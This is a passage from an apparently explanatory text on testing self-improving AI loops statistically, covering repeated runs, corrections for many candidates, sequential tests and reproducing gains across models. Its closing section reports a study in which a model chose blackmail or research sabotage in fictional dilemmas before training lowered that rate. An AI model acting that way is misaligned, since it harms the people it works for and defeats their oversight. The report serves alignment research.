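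Running each task several times helps when tasks are scarce. The d in the formula includes both prediction noise and real differences in how the change affects different tasks. Averaging over K runs per task divides only the prediction noise by K. In the invented rerun of the old prompt, 12% of tasks changed outcome, so about 0.12 of the airline's 0.14 would be prediction noise and the other 0.02 would be real differences. Four runs per task would reduce the total to 0.02 + 0.12/4 = 0.05, and the airline could detect a 3-point gain with about 340 tasks instead of 960. Both the 0.14 and the 0.12 are rough estimates, so the airline should allow a margin above 340 tasks.

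Running each task four times instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed from 960 to 340, but raises the number of conversations per prompt from 960 to 1,360. If a new task costs no more than another run of an old one, the airline should add tasks rather than repeat old ones.

Averaging repeated runs helps more when the two versions are similar. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that the data noise in their difference was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Versions that differ by one sentence are probably also similar enough for repeated runs to be worthwhile. When versions are less similar, extra runs stop helping sooner. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and by the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to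 about 6.6.

### When the change involves training

A single trained model is only one sample of what the training method produces, however many tasks it attempts. Sahu and Pandey (2026) had to withdraw a claim for this reason in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They were fine-tuning an agent that operates websites from screenshots, and on a copy of the job site Indeed it would not click the "Remote" filter because it misread the filter as already on. In an earlier draft, they reported 0 successes in 14 and concluded that training could not fix the fault.

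They then repeated the training with five seeds. When the agent should have clicked the filter, it did so at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The earlier result of 0 of 14 was at the bottom of a very wide range. These rates measure how often the agent makes the right click, not whether it completes the task, but they refute the claim that training cannot teach the click. Without repetition, a loop can discard good methods as well as keep useless ones.

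To find the source of the variation, Sahu and Pandey trained the agent on three separately collected batches of data with eight seeds each. Testing the same trained model again gave the same result, so more test runs would not have exposed the variation. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. The batch of training data explained 48% on the Indeed task, so changing only the seed would have missed much of the variation. Most of the rest was variation between training runs that they could not attribute to either the seed or the batch. One configuration, trained twice without any change, scored 0.05 and then 0.86.

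The data batches also had to be independent. When Sahu and Pandey took subsets of one batch instead of collecting new ones, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the worst failures, with scores below 0.10, fell from 3 of 10 runs to 0 of 24.

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. By the paper's calculation, five or fewer are enough to show that a repair beats an agent that almost never makes the right click, while distinguishing two unreliable repairs whose rates differ by 18 points takes about 46 runs of each. An average can also be a poor summary. In ten runs on the Indeed task, the results seemed to fall into two groups, near 0.09 and near 0.80, so listing every run is more informative.

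Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built repetition into a research agent's acceptance rule. Their agent adjusts the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. It searches with single runs, but the system does not credit its best configuration until an audit has taken these steps:

1. Train the baseline with ten seeds and calculate the mean and standard deviation σ of its score.
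2. Train the agent's leading configurations again with seeds that played no part in the search.
3. Credit a configuration only if its new mean beats the baseline mean by at least 2σ and every run meets the safety requirements.

In a rendezvous task, the baseline ended 4.04 metres from the target on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.26 metres. The credited configuration averaged 0.101 metres over ten new seeds, a gain of about 15σ. In a docking task with a zone that the spacecraft must not enter, the gain was 5.2σ and all ten runs were safe.

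The new seeds also changed which configuration won. In the docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run, from a narrow network, scored 0.33. Over ten new seeds that network averaged 0.61, while a wider one averaged 0.38 and varied much less. The wider network was the audit's final choice. The gains in both tasks were so large, however, that they hardly tested the 2σ threshold. With ten runs on each side, 2σ is about 4.5 standard errors of the difference, so the rule would reject many small but real improvements.

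Testing whether a loop has improved its own improvement procedure also requires repeating the whole procedure. Yang and Xu ran an original procedure and a rewritten one from scratch three times each. Agents from the rewritten procedure passed 229 of 297 held-out attempts, compared with 166 for the original. The three runs scored 79, 84 and 66 out of 99 under the rewritten procedure and 42, 82 and 42 under the original. Because the claim is about the procedure, the unit of comparison is the whole run, which gives three observations on each side and a p-value of 0.15. With so few runs, p could not have fallen below 0.05 even if every rewritten run had outscored every original run.

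### What an independent repetition adds

The share of accepted changes that are real improvements depends on the share of proposals that were good. John Ioannidis explained this for medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals help, and that each test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

| Invented example | Real improvements | No improvement | Share real |
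|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass one test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 64 | about 2 | 97% |

After one test, more than a third of the accepted changes are worthless, although the error rate was only 5%. A second test removes nearly all of the worthless changes. Only the 125 changes that passed the first test need it, so it adds only an eighth to the number of tests. However, 16 real improvements fail the second test, in addition to the 20 that the first test missed.

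The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of proposals help. If only 2% help, 25% of accepted changes are real improvements after one test and 84% after two. A loose acceptance rule also lowers the share of accepted changes that are real. Yang and Xu calculated that a candidate with no real effect would pass their rule about 28% of the time. They accepted this because the rule decided only which candidates the loop kept, and they based their claims on held-out tasks.

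Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

The jump from 64% to 97% assumes that a useless change which passed by luck has only the usual 5% chance of passing again. For the airline, this requires new tasks as well as new runs. The sentence must also stay unchanged, because an edit after the first test makes it a new candidate. A change to a training method also needs new training runs on newly collected data. A second test does little to guard against faults in the scorer, because a scorer that wrongly passes an agent that does nothing will do so in both tests.

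In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used a confirmation of this kind for a household agent that edits its own weights between work sessions. The agent could test its edits on practice tasks, where the system labelled differences within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping an edit, it had to run one comparison on 256 tasks reserved for this purpose. In the last of four sessions, an edit that had raised the completion rate on the practice tasks showed no improvement on the reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew it. An edit from an earlier session had passed, cutting wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points. In a later, much larger test on other tasks, the cut was 6.4 points, so the estimate from the confirmation was accurate.

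### Cost and when to stop

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the expected gain shrinks. At the typical noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 5-point gain takes only 2 runs of each agent on all 500 tasks, while a 2-point gain takes about 9 and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures account only for prediction noise, so they apply to performance on those 500 problems and are less informative about other software problems.

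Repeating runs only where the decision is in doubt saves money. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running every combination in one study three times would have cost about $7,500. The study therefore used three runs of every unchanged agent to establish the noise floor, single runs for 15 of the 24 modified versions, and further runs for the other nine. This works only if the modifications leave the noise about the same, which they may not, as the narrow and wide docking networks showed.

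*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run experiments together, has a similar rule. The system accepts a gain above 2σ at once, reruns a smaller gain with a second seed, and rejects changes that bring no gain. This saves runs, but a useless change will show a gain above 2σ about 8% of the time if both scores come from single runs and the noise is roughly normal. The same threshold is far stricter in the aerospace audit, which compares averages of ten runs. If others will reuse a finding, even a large gain should be checked with a second run.

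More runs per task stop being useful once the remaining prediction noise is small compared with the data noise. The airline can stop gaining from more tasks once the interval around the gain lies entirely above or entirely below the smallest useful effect, but it still has to keep to the stopping rule it chose beforehand. It may also decide that a small gain is not worth proving, and either drop the change or keep it provisionally.

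The airline expected a gain of 5 points, which takes about 350 new tasks to detect with one run each. If the true gain is 3 points, that test would miss it more than half the time. If the airline has only about 350 suitable conversations from separate incidents, it can run both prompts four times on each and compare the averages, which means running 2,800 conversations in total.

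## Correcting for many candidates and a reused test set

The p-value of 0.018 for the airline's result is valid only if the proposer wrote one sentence and the airline tested it once, but improvement loops rarely work that way. A proposer may score eight sentences and submit the best, write more the next day after seeing those scores, and run all of them on the same 200 tasks. Each of these practices makes a lucky result more likely than the p-value indicates.

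### Where the extra luck comes from

Sun and colleagues separate three problems: choosing the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks.

Suppose the airline tests eight sentences that bring no real improvement and looks only at the highest measured gain. If each sentence changes the outcome of about 28 of the 200 tasks, its measured gain has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight gains averages about 1.42 standard errors above zero, or 3.8 points. With forty such sentences, it averages about 5.7 points, nearly the airline's whole gain of 6.

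In practice the errors overlap, because every sentence is compared with the same run of the old prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance was common to all candidates in a round, which would lower the two figures to about 2.7 and 4.0 points. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It inflates real improvements too, because the highest score among several good prompts usually includes some luck. Hu and Tang chose the best of four prompts on 16 tasks. On other tasks, its lead over the round's average prompt was between 1% and 51% of the lead measured on those 16, depending on the model and the type of task.

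The risk of a false acceptance grows with the number of rounds, even if each round tests only one candidate. If no candidate in 20 rounds is a real improvement, a test with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Keeping any candidate that scores higher is a much looser rule. With 28 discordant tasks, a prompt with a useless sentence added scores strictly higher than the old prompt about 43% of the time, so 20 such rounds on fresh tasks would produce eight or nine false acceptances on average.

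Reusing the tasks creates a different problem. Suppose two rejected sentences each gained 2 points by luck. If the proposer sees those scores, it may put both sentences into its next candidate, which could then gain 4 points on the same 200 tasks without being any better. Adjusting for the number of tests does not correct for this, because the usual corrections assume that whoever wrote the candidate knew nothing about the tasks used to judge it. Fresh tasks in every round would solve this problem but not the other two.

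### Dividing the error rate among candidates

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of candidates. The airline's sentence has a p-value of 0.018, which would pass the 0.05 threshold if it were the only candidate. Because it was the best of eight, the threshold drops to 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and it fails. It would have needed to win at least 22 of the 28 discordant tasks, since 21 wins give a p-value of 0.00627.

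Every sentence that the proposer scored on the selection set counts towards the eight, including those it threw away. Sentences it tried only on the proposal tasks do not count, because their scores there don't reflect luck on the selection set. The airline can therefore let the proposer screen any number of sentences on the proposal tasks and submit only one for the real test.

The correction requires more tasks. To detect a true gain of 5 points with 80% power, the airline needs about 350 tasks if it tests one candidate and about 620 if it tests eight. The airline also has to know the number of tests in advance, which is a problem for a loop with no planned end.

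### PACE: betting on each task

PACE, which Shawn published in June 2026, replaces the fixed number of tasks with a running bet. The stake starts at 1. Each task that only the candidate solves multiplies it by 1.5, each task that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 0.5, and all other tasks leave it unchanged. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

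If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each discordant task. Each such task multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.5, so the stake does not grow on average. A stake that starts at 1 and does not grow on average can reach 20 in at most one case out of 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the stake is checked. The airline can therefore check after every task without raising the error rate above 5%. For an error rate of 1%, the stake would have to reach 100.

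Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. The airline's result ends at

1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁸ ≈ 13,

which is too low. Whether PACE accepts the sentence therefore depends on whether the stake had already reached 20 along the way. If the first eight discordant tasks were all wins, PACE would have accepted the sentence and never seen the losses. If the eight losses came first, the stake would never have reached 20. Of all possible orders of 20 wins and 8 losses, about 56% lead to acceptance. The airline should shuffle the tasks once before the test and keep that order, because anyone who can choose the order afterwards can choose the result.

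The size of the bet also matters. With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant tasks. A candidate with 60 wins and 40 losses has a p-value of about 0.028 on the sign test, but its stake ends near 0.03. A smaller bet would detect such narrow advantages but need more tasks to confirm clear ones. At the airline's 71% win rate, the stake takes about 33 discordant tasks on average to reach 20, or roughly 230 tasks in total.

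Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solve school mathematics problems under an editable prompt. Acceptance decisions used 40 problems, and the audit of each decision used another 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it was the only large improvement available. Keep-if-better accepted three or slightly more changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were false acceptances according to the audit. PACE accepted only the deletion.

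An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did exactly as well, so this experiment is stronger evidence for testing in general than for betting. PACE's advantage was that it stopped early, using about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better. When deleting the harmful instruction was worth only about 18 points, PACE runs gained 14 points on average and keep-if-better runs gained 18, though 17% of the changes keep-if-better accepted were false improvements.

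Shawn also ran loops in which no large improvement was available. According to the audit, 72 to 100% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were false, while every statistical rule in the comparison accepted fewer than one change per run.

PACE's guarantee covers only one decision, so a hundred useless candidates in a run could still produce five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the tasks used to judge it. For loops that reuse their tasks, Shawn relies on experiments, not proof. One alternative in the paper corrects across rounds, but at an error level of 1% it was so strict that it missed the one real improvement.

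### REUSE: limiting what the proposer learns

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues published REUSE, a rule that covers a whole run on one reused selection set. It keeps the chance that the loop accepts even one useless change below a level α that the user chooses, such as 5%. It does this by restricting what the proposer learns and by dividing the error budget in an unusual way.

The proposer may study separate development tasks in any detail, but each round it is told only whether the rule accepted a candidate on the selection set and, if so, which one. By round 10, it has received a list of nine such decisions. For any given list, the proposer would have written the same candidates whatever the selection tasks were, so a sign test is valid for each candidate. Nobody knows beforehand which list will occur, so the error budget has to cover every possible list.

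Suppose the rule has accepted 2 changes in nine rounds with 4 candidates each. The two acceptances can fall in 36 different pairs of rounds, and each can be any of 4 candidates, which makes 36 × 16 = 576 possible histories. With 4 candidates in round 10, there are 2,304 comparisons to cover. In general, each candidate gets the budget

δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where t is the round, p the number of earlier acceptances, K the number of candidates per round, and C(t−1, p) the number of ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. The first two factors spread the budget over rounds and over numbers of acceptances so that the total never exceeds α. In the example,

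δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 64) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

REUSE allocates part of δ to the sign test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If each gets half, a candidate in round 10 needs 27 straight wins to pass. The airline's test had only 28 discordant tasks, so the new prompt would have had to win all of them.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Error budget per candidate | Straight wins needed | Tasks needed to detect a 5-point gain |
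|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 10 | about 720 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | about 1,170 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 27 | about 2,090 |
| 50 | 5 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 55 | about 4,260 |

The table assumes 4 candidates per round, an even split of δ and the airline's share of discordant tasks, 0.14. The last column uses the paper's formula for the smallest detectable gain, √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of discordant tasks and n the number of tasks. Between the first and third rows, the error budget shrinks by a factor of about 190,000, but the number of tasks slightly less than triples because it depends only on the logarithm of the budget. A long run on a reused set is therefore feasible for a team with thousands of tasks, but not for the airline. The airline's sentence would fail even as the only candidate in the first round, since REUSE reserves three quarters of the error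 budget for later rounds and later acceptances.

To test the rule, Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates, and they used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. They ran every rule 30 times with 2,000 selection examples and 30 times with 10,000.

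With 2,000 examples, five rules modelled on current self-improving systems made between 34 and 89 false acceptances over the 30 runs. The highest share of false acceptances was 20.7% of all acceptances, from a rule that keeps a population of good versions. REUSE made about 96 acceptances, none of them false. Its final gain was 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for keep-if-better.

Much of this benefit came from testing at all. A plain paired test at 5%, with no correction, made 4 false acceptances in about 190. A rule that divided the 5% evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons made no false acceptances, but gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples. The thresholds don't easily explain the gap between this rule and REUSE, because once REUSE has accepted a change, its threshold is stricter than the evenly divided one from the seventh round at the latest. REUSE lets the proposer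 screen candidates on development data first, which may explain part of the gap.

The guarantee holds only if the proposer receives nothing from the selection set beyond a list of decisions. If an engineer reads the failed conversations in that set and gives the proposer a hint, the count of histories no longer covers all the information the proposer has received. The experiment also used thousands of predictions that each took little compute, and nobody has yet shown REUSE working on agents whose tasks are long conversations.

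### How far loops overstate their own progress

The most careful measurement of the problem is Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, published in October 2026. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting messages sent to a bank and solving school mathematics problems, producing four candidate rewrites per round for 20 rounds. Hu and Tang used a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks to decide which rewrites to keep, and 600 other tasks to measure true accuracy. The main comparisons had eight runs for each rule and setting.

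Under keep-if-better, the final score on the selection set exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The gap was about 15 points smaller with 256 tasks in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the bank messages, it was 10.5 points smaller, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Established tools have the same weakness. GEPA, a prompt optimiser that learns from records of past runs, reported an 18.8-point gain on the bank messages when it selected on 16 tasks, but the real gain was 1.2 points. When it started from an already good instruction, it reported a 25-point gain on each of the two tasks that Hu and Tang tried, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of instructions, reported a 5-point gain on the bank messages but returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the original.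 The reported gains are based on the scores that the optimisers use for selection, so they do not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

Hiding the selection set from the proposer reduces the overstatement of gains, but most of it can remain. Hamm and Zhang ran a keep-if-better loop for 100 decisions on 60 selection tasks, ten from each of six categories. In half of the runs, the proposer, which edited the prompt, saw failures from the selection set. In the other half, it saw failures from separate tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop's apparent gain was too high by 0.068 when the proposer could see the selection set and by 0.046 when it could not. The difference was 0.022, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.041.

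Two thirds of the overstatement remained when the editor could not see the selection set, and came from choosing among many prompts on a small set. With 240 tasks, the overstatement was about 0.01 in both conditions and indistinguishable from zero. Editors who saw the selection set got all their feedback from the same few tasks, while the others kept getting new ones, so some of the difference between conditions could come from the variety of the feedback. For this reason, Hamm and Zhang do not attribute the results to visibility alone when they report that runs with a visible selection set ended with 0.046 less real improvement.

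A small audit removes the bias from the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 tasks not used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the budget for a loop with 16 selection tasks, and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so the audit shows whether a loop's reported gain is roughly right but cannot confirm a gain of a few points.

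### Whether stricter rules give better systems

It would be natural to expect that a loop with fewer false acceptances ends with a better system. The evidence is divided.

Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules over whole runs. The first was the sign test at 5%. The second chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how often proposals help, and accepted a candidate only if its expected true gain was positive. None of them beat keep-if-better. With 16 selection tasks, the pilot-run rule ended 2.1 points lower than keep-if-better on average (95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher), and the split-half rule ended 1.6 points lower. On question classification, the sign test ended 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger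 one.

The sign test fell behind keep-if-better because it accepted so few changes. On 16 tasks, a candidate needs at least five wins without a loss to pass at 5%, so the sign test accepted only 3 changes in 32 runs, while keep-if-better accepted 69. Of those 69, 19 lowered the true accuracy, but the others included the large early gains. PACE would do no better on a set this small, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in the pre-registered runs. In their exploratory runs, a betting test of the same kind accepted nothing with 16 tasks, and with 64 tasks it gained less than keep-if-better on question classification.

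The same rules looked good when Hu and Tang judged single decisions, each on freshly drawn tasks. With 16 tasks, keep-if-better lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, PACE left it roughly unchanged, and the rule with the pilot run raised it by 0.28. Whole runs differ because they reuse the same selection set. Lock-in may then make keep-if-better stricter by itself, because later candidates have to beat the incumbent's lucky score. In one small exploratory comparison, drawing new tasks every round doubled the number of acceptances and lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. With only three runs on each side, this is weak evidence against combining fresh tasks with a rule that accepts any positive difference.

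By contrast, SAGE (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) improved on SkillOpt by replacing only its keep-if-better rule. It kept SkillOpt's proposer, which edits an agent's skill document. The new rule counts wins and losses task by task, can weigh a loss more heavily than a win, limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break, and requires a significant result on a paired test. Across five benchmarks and four language models, with the same number of proposed edits and tokens for each method, SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. On LiveMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the score with DeepSeek-V4 rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

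| Study | What the loop edited | Repeated runs | Final result of the stricter rule against keep-if-better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawn | Prompts, with one large improvement planted | 5 per model | Equal for one model; 20 points higher for the other, but within the noise |
| Sun and colleagues | A small prediction program | 30 per set size | Equal |
| Hu and Tang | Prompts | 8 per setting | No better, and clearly worse in some settings |
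| Wang and colleagues | Skill documents | None reported | Higher in 20 of 20 settings |

Twenty wins out of twenty are very unlikely to be luck, even though Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. A more serious concern is that SAGE may have had a systematic advantage, because they tuned three of its settings on held-out data, while keep-if-better has nothing to tune. A version of SAGE that counts losses but leaves out the significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, and the test added the other 2.5. The result is therefore better evidence for checking what an edit breaks than for demanding more statistical certainty.

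The other three studies are fairly consistent, given how many tasks they had and how large the available gains were. The improvement that Shawn planted was worth more than 50 points, so a strict test could hardly miss it. Sun and colleagues had at least 2,000 examples, enough for a strict test to find most of the gains that mattered. Hu and Tang compared the rules on 16 and 64 tasks, where a strict test misses ordinary gains. In their study, a larger selection set helped more than a stricter rule. Going from 16 to 256 tasks raised the final gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but required running sixteen times as many tasks. The larger set did not clearly help on the mathematics problems.

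A loop can evidently reach a good result while accepting many useless changes. In the forest experiment, nearly a fifth of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were false, yet its final program was as good as REUSE's. A useless change usually does little harm, and a later one can make up for it, but accepting useless changes makes it harder to know which changes worked. If the airline only wants a good prompt, it can let the loop accept changes freely and test the final prompt once on new tasks. If it wants to copy "confirm before any cancellation" into its other agents' prompts because the sentence is known to help, it needs a strict test of that sentence.

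### What the airline should do with its result

Suppose the proposer admits that the sentence was the best of eight. The result on the 200 old tasks then fails the correction, and further analysis of those tasks cannot change that. If the airline now stops changing the sentence and tests it alone on tasks that nobody has used, it does not have to retest all eight. The new test has one candidate, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies. The earlier search does not affect this threshold because it did not use the new tasks. For a 5-point gain, the airline still needs the roughly 350 new tasks calculated earlier.

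If the airline keeps running the loop afterwards, a few hundred tasks are too few for REUSE's full guarantee. The airline should therefore keep the changes the loop accepts only provisionally, and report progress only from tasks outside the loop. Those tasks also become part of the selection set once the airline uses them to drop changes that look bad.

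## Reproducing the result in another environment

Suppose the airline has now run both prompts on 350 new tasks and measured a gain of about 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. The gain is probably real, but all the evidence comes from one model, one booking system and conversations in English. The airline also wants to use the sentence on its Spanish-language line, and it expects to replace the model within a year. More runs of the same test can't show whether the sentence would help in Spanish or with a different model.

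### What to vary

| What changes | If the gain persists, it did not depend on | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the same source | The particular tasks in the first test | Next month's conversations |
| Dataset | How someone collected or wrote the first tasks | Staff pose as customers |
| Model | One model's habits | A model from another company |
| Scale | The size of the model or the length of its training | A smaller model from the same family |
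| Hardware or software | Speed, numerical precision or library versions | Another hosting provider |
| Tool setup | How the tools behave | A booking system that has its own confirmation step |
| Implementation | Details that the description leaves out | An engineer who has not seen the sentence writes a new one |

The airline should change one thing at a time at first. If it switches the model and the language together and the gain disappears, it can't tell which change was responsible. Once the single changes have passed, it should test some combinations, because a sentence that works with the new model in English and with the old model in Spanish may still fail with the new model in Spanish.

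Testing every combination is rarely practical. Three models, two languages and two booking systems make twelve combinations, of which the airline has tested one. At 350 tasks and two prompts per test, testing the other eleven would take 7,700 conversations. Testing only the four that differ from the current setup in one respect would take 2,800. The airline should choose which to test based on where it will reuse the finding. For example, it has good reason to test a second model if the current one is about to be replaced, but little reason to test a second hosting provider if it has no plans to move.

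The airline must also decide beforehand what counts as success. If it wants to claim that the sentence helps in all four new environments, each test can use the ordinary 5% threshold, because the sentence has to pass every one. That claim is hard to establish, because even if the sentence helps everywhere, four tests with 80% power would all succeed only 41% of the time. If the airline wants to claim only that the sentence helps in at least one environment, it needs the same correction as for testing several candidates.

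### Rerunning the old version too

The incumbent has to run alongside the candidate in each new environment, because a score from one environment is not a baseline for another. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public competition to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics cards. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records. Record 21 took 2.933 minutes when it was set. The same record took 2.997 minutes after a change in the timing rules and 3.014 minutes on newer software. Record 22 took 2.990 minutes, which was faster than both later times for record 21 but would have looked slower against the original time.

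People and AI agents enter the speedrun under the same rules, and by March 2026 agents had shared the credit for four records. Entrants may not alter the training or validation data, and must supply enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. The code is public, so others can rerun it. But the rules don't require entrants to report failed attempts, so an agent that has tried hundreds of variants should make new runs of its final version and calculate the p-value from those runs.

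Jordan and colleagues waived the statistical test for changes that only made the code run faster, since these should not affect what the model learns. A participant later tested such records and found that records 23 and 24 averaged a loss of 3.281, just above the target. Records 22 and 25 very probably missed it too. Jordan thinks the cause was a change he made while re-timing record 21 on the newer software, not the records themselves. He had altered some constants that control numerical precision, expecting a small improvement. Even a rerun that is supposed to change nothing therefore needs its result checked.

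These checks establish that a record is fast on one dataset and one kind of machine, but not that its methods suit larger models. Jordan concedes that some of them probably do not. There is some evidence that the methods combined still work at larger scale. The October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline.

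### Karpathy's transfer to a larger model

Karpathy's 11% speed-up is a good example of agent-made changes that still worked on a larger model. The agent found its 20 changes on a 12-layer model, which is about the size of GPT-1 according to *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). The larger model had 24 layers. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long such a model must train on eight H100 cards to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. In March 2026 the changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

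The new version is unlikely to have passed the CORE threshold of 0.2565 by luck. Karpathy ran it five times, and its average score was 0.2690, higher than the best of the previous version's seven runs, which scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677. But its validation loss was 0.71808, barely better than the previous version's 0.71854, so Karpathy did not shorten the training any further.

The result shows that a set of changes found cheaply on a small model can still help when the number of layers doubles. It leaves several things open:

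- Some of the 20 changes may do nothing or even harm at 24 layers.
- Both models use the same codebase and the same way of measuring progress, so another training program might not benefit.
- All five runs read the training data in the same order. Karpathy had noticed that other orders gave somewhat better results, and the gain might differ with them.
- Twice the depth is a small step compared with the distance to the largest models.

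Removing the changes one at a time from the full set would address the first of these. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. When the team had them remove components one by one and readjust some settings, the best result improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse. These pruning rounds made up only about 5% of all runs.

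Kahn quotes Karpathy's plan to tune small models and promote the best ideas to "increasingly larger scales". This saves money because only a few candidates reach the expensive tests. But it can miss ideas that help only at large scale, because they would be eliminated in the small-model tests.

An older setting in the same project did not carry over to a larger model. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, to about half a million tokens on the 12-layer model. A 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch size and training for slightly less time cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Karpathy then replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. Such a formula may work for more models than a fixed number, but it also needs testing at several depths.

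Reproducing a change is different from reproducing the method that found it. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran *autoresearch* overnight on company data and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments. This is some evidence that the loop is useful elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about Karpathy's 20 changes, which Lütke was not testing.

### Choices that reversed

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks to design an image classifier. It ran about a hundred experiments, each meant to change one thing. The agent first worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, and a model of 5.8 million parameters. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a model of 22 million parameters. Three choices that it had settled in the first phase turned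 out to be wrong in the second:

| Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | CIFAR-10, smaller model | CIFAR-100, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (targets slightly below full certainty) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path (switching off parts of the model at random) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a model to memorise its training images. A larger model with fewer images per class is more prone to memorising, so the reversals could plausibly have a common cause. The experiment can't confirm this because the dataset and the model size changed together. Safdar and Saadeldin add that differences in the evaluation procedure may explain part of the effect. The label-smoothing result on CIFAR-10 is also doubtful, since the 0.13-point difference amounts to 13 of the 10,000 test images and the whole programme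 ran only once.

The agent's behaviour at the transition is the more useful finding. It kept the old settings in the new phase without comment, and reconsidered them only after a person told it to re-tune the training recipe for the new scale. It then needed several experiments to recover from settings that had once been improvements. A loop that builds on its own earlier findings will probably make this mistake by default, because a keep-if-better rule doesn't prompt it to revisit earlier decisions.

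Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the regime in which each finding was accepted and automatically retesting the most important findings whenever the regime changes. They have not tried this, but it would take few resources. Some findings would pass, such as the finding that deeper models beat wider ones of the same size, which held in both phases. The airline could automatically rerun its comparison with and without the sentence whenever it replaces the model.

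### A test that differs from the training material

A gain can fail to carry over even when the model stays the same, because the change was fitted to one kind of test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 22% of the time. The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and the rate fell to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

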